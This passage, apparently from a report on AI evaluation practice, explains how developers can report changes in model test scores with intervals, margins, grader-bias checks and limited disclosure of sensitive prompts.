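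| Number of comparisons | Readers take the most extreme of nine results at face value |
| Changes to the prompts, grader or format | Readers mistake a stricter grader for a less honest model |
| The verdict, and the rule behind it | "On par" makes an undetermined result sound reassuring |
| Which breakdowns the developer planned | Readers mistake the lowest of many subgroup scores for a real weakness |

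A test's format can change the measured difference between two models, even when both take the test in the same format. In the virology test that Reed and colleagues examined, OpenAI asked models to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reporting only "no change on the virology test" would have hidden an improvement in a dangerous ability.

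If the interval were −5.3 to −0.7, as in the earlier variant where 25 prompts got worse, the developer should write that honesty declined and add that the test can't show whether the decline exceeds 3 points. The rest of the paragraph would need only new numbers.

### Length, cost and secrecy

A developer with 60 measures can't write a paragraph like this for each one, but it can describe the shared method once and give each measure a table row with both scores, the difference, its interval, the margin and the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers describe shared test conditions once, and they provide a three-page template. Even a one-line summary can include the difference, its interval and the conclusion, as in "Honesty scored 2 points lower (−4.1 to +0.1), which does not settle whether it declined."

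Most of these items add almost no expense, because the developer already has the data. Rerunning the old model and adding prompts do cost money, which is hardest on smaller organisations. Abbas and colleagues let volunteers check a new version of a test on a random sample, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data, and warn that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. Using 20% of the prompts makes the interval about 2.2 times (√5) as wide. A small budget justifies reporting more results as undetermined, but not leaving out the interval.

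Developers also have good reasons to keep some prompts secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let future models train on the answers. But nothing in the model paragraph reveals a prompt. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. The body should say whether it recalculated the interval or only read the developer's description. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example, with dangerous parts removed, carries little risk. An example would also help readers judge whether a 3-point margin is reasonable by showing what a failure looks like.

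### When bias matters more than sampling variation

A more serious objection is that a precise interval can make a biased test look trustworthy. If a grader's bias against the new model's writing style caused the whole 2-point fall, the interval in the example paragraph would not show this.

The developer should report the interval, say what it leaves out, and check the most likely source of bias. Omitting the interval wouldn't reduce the bias, and readers would know about neither the sampling error nor the bias. In the 500-prompt example, only 30 prompts changed outcome, so graders who don't know which model wrote each response could regrade all 60 responses in an afternoon. If they overturned six of the 20 apparent declines and none of the ten improvements, the fall would shrink from 2 points to 0.8 points, since (14 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.8%.

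This check would miss prompts where the grader wrongly gave both models the same verdict, so the reviewers should also sample the other 470. Even if they found no errors in 100 of those, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or 14 of the 470 prompts. If all 14 errors favoured the same model, correcting them would move the delta by 2.8 points, enough to turn the fall into a rise or more than double it. A developer that can't do a larger check should publish the small check's result and describe the interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.
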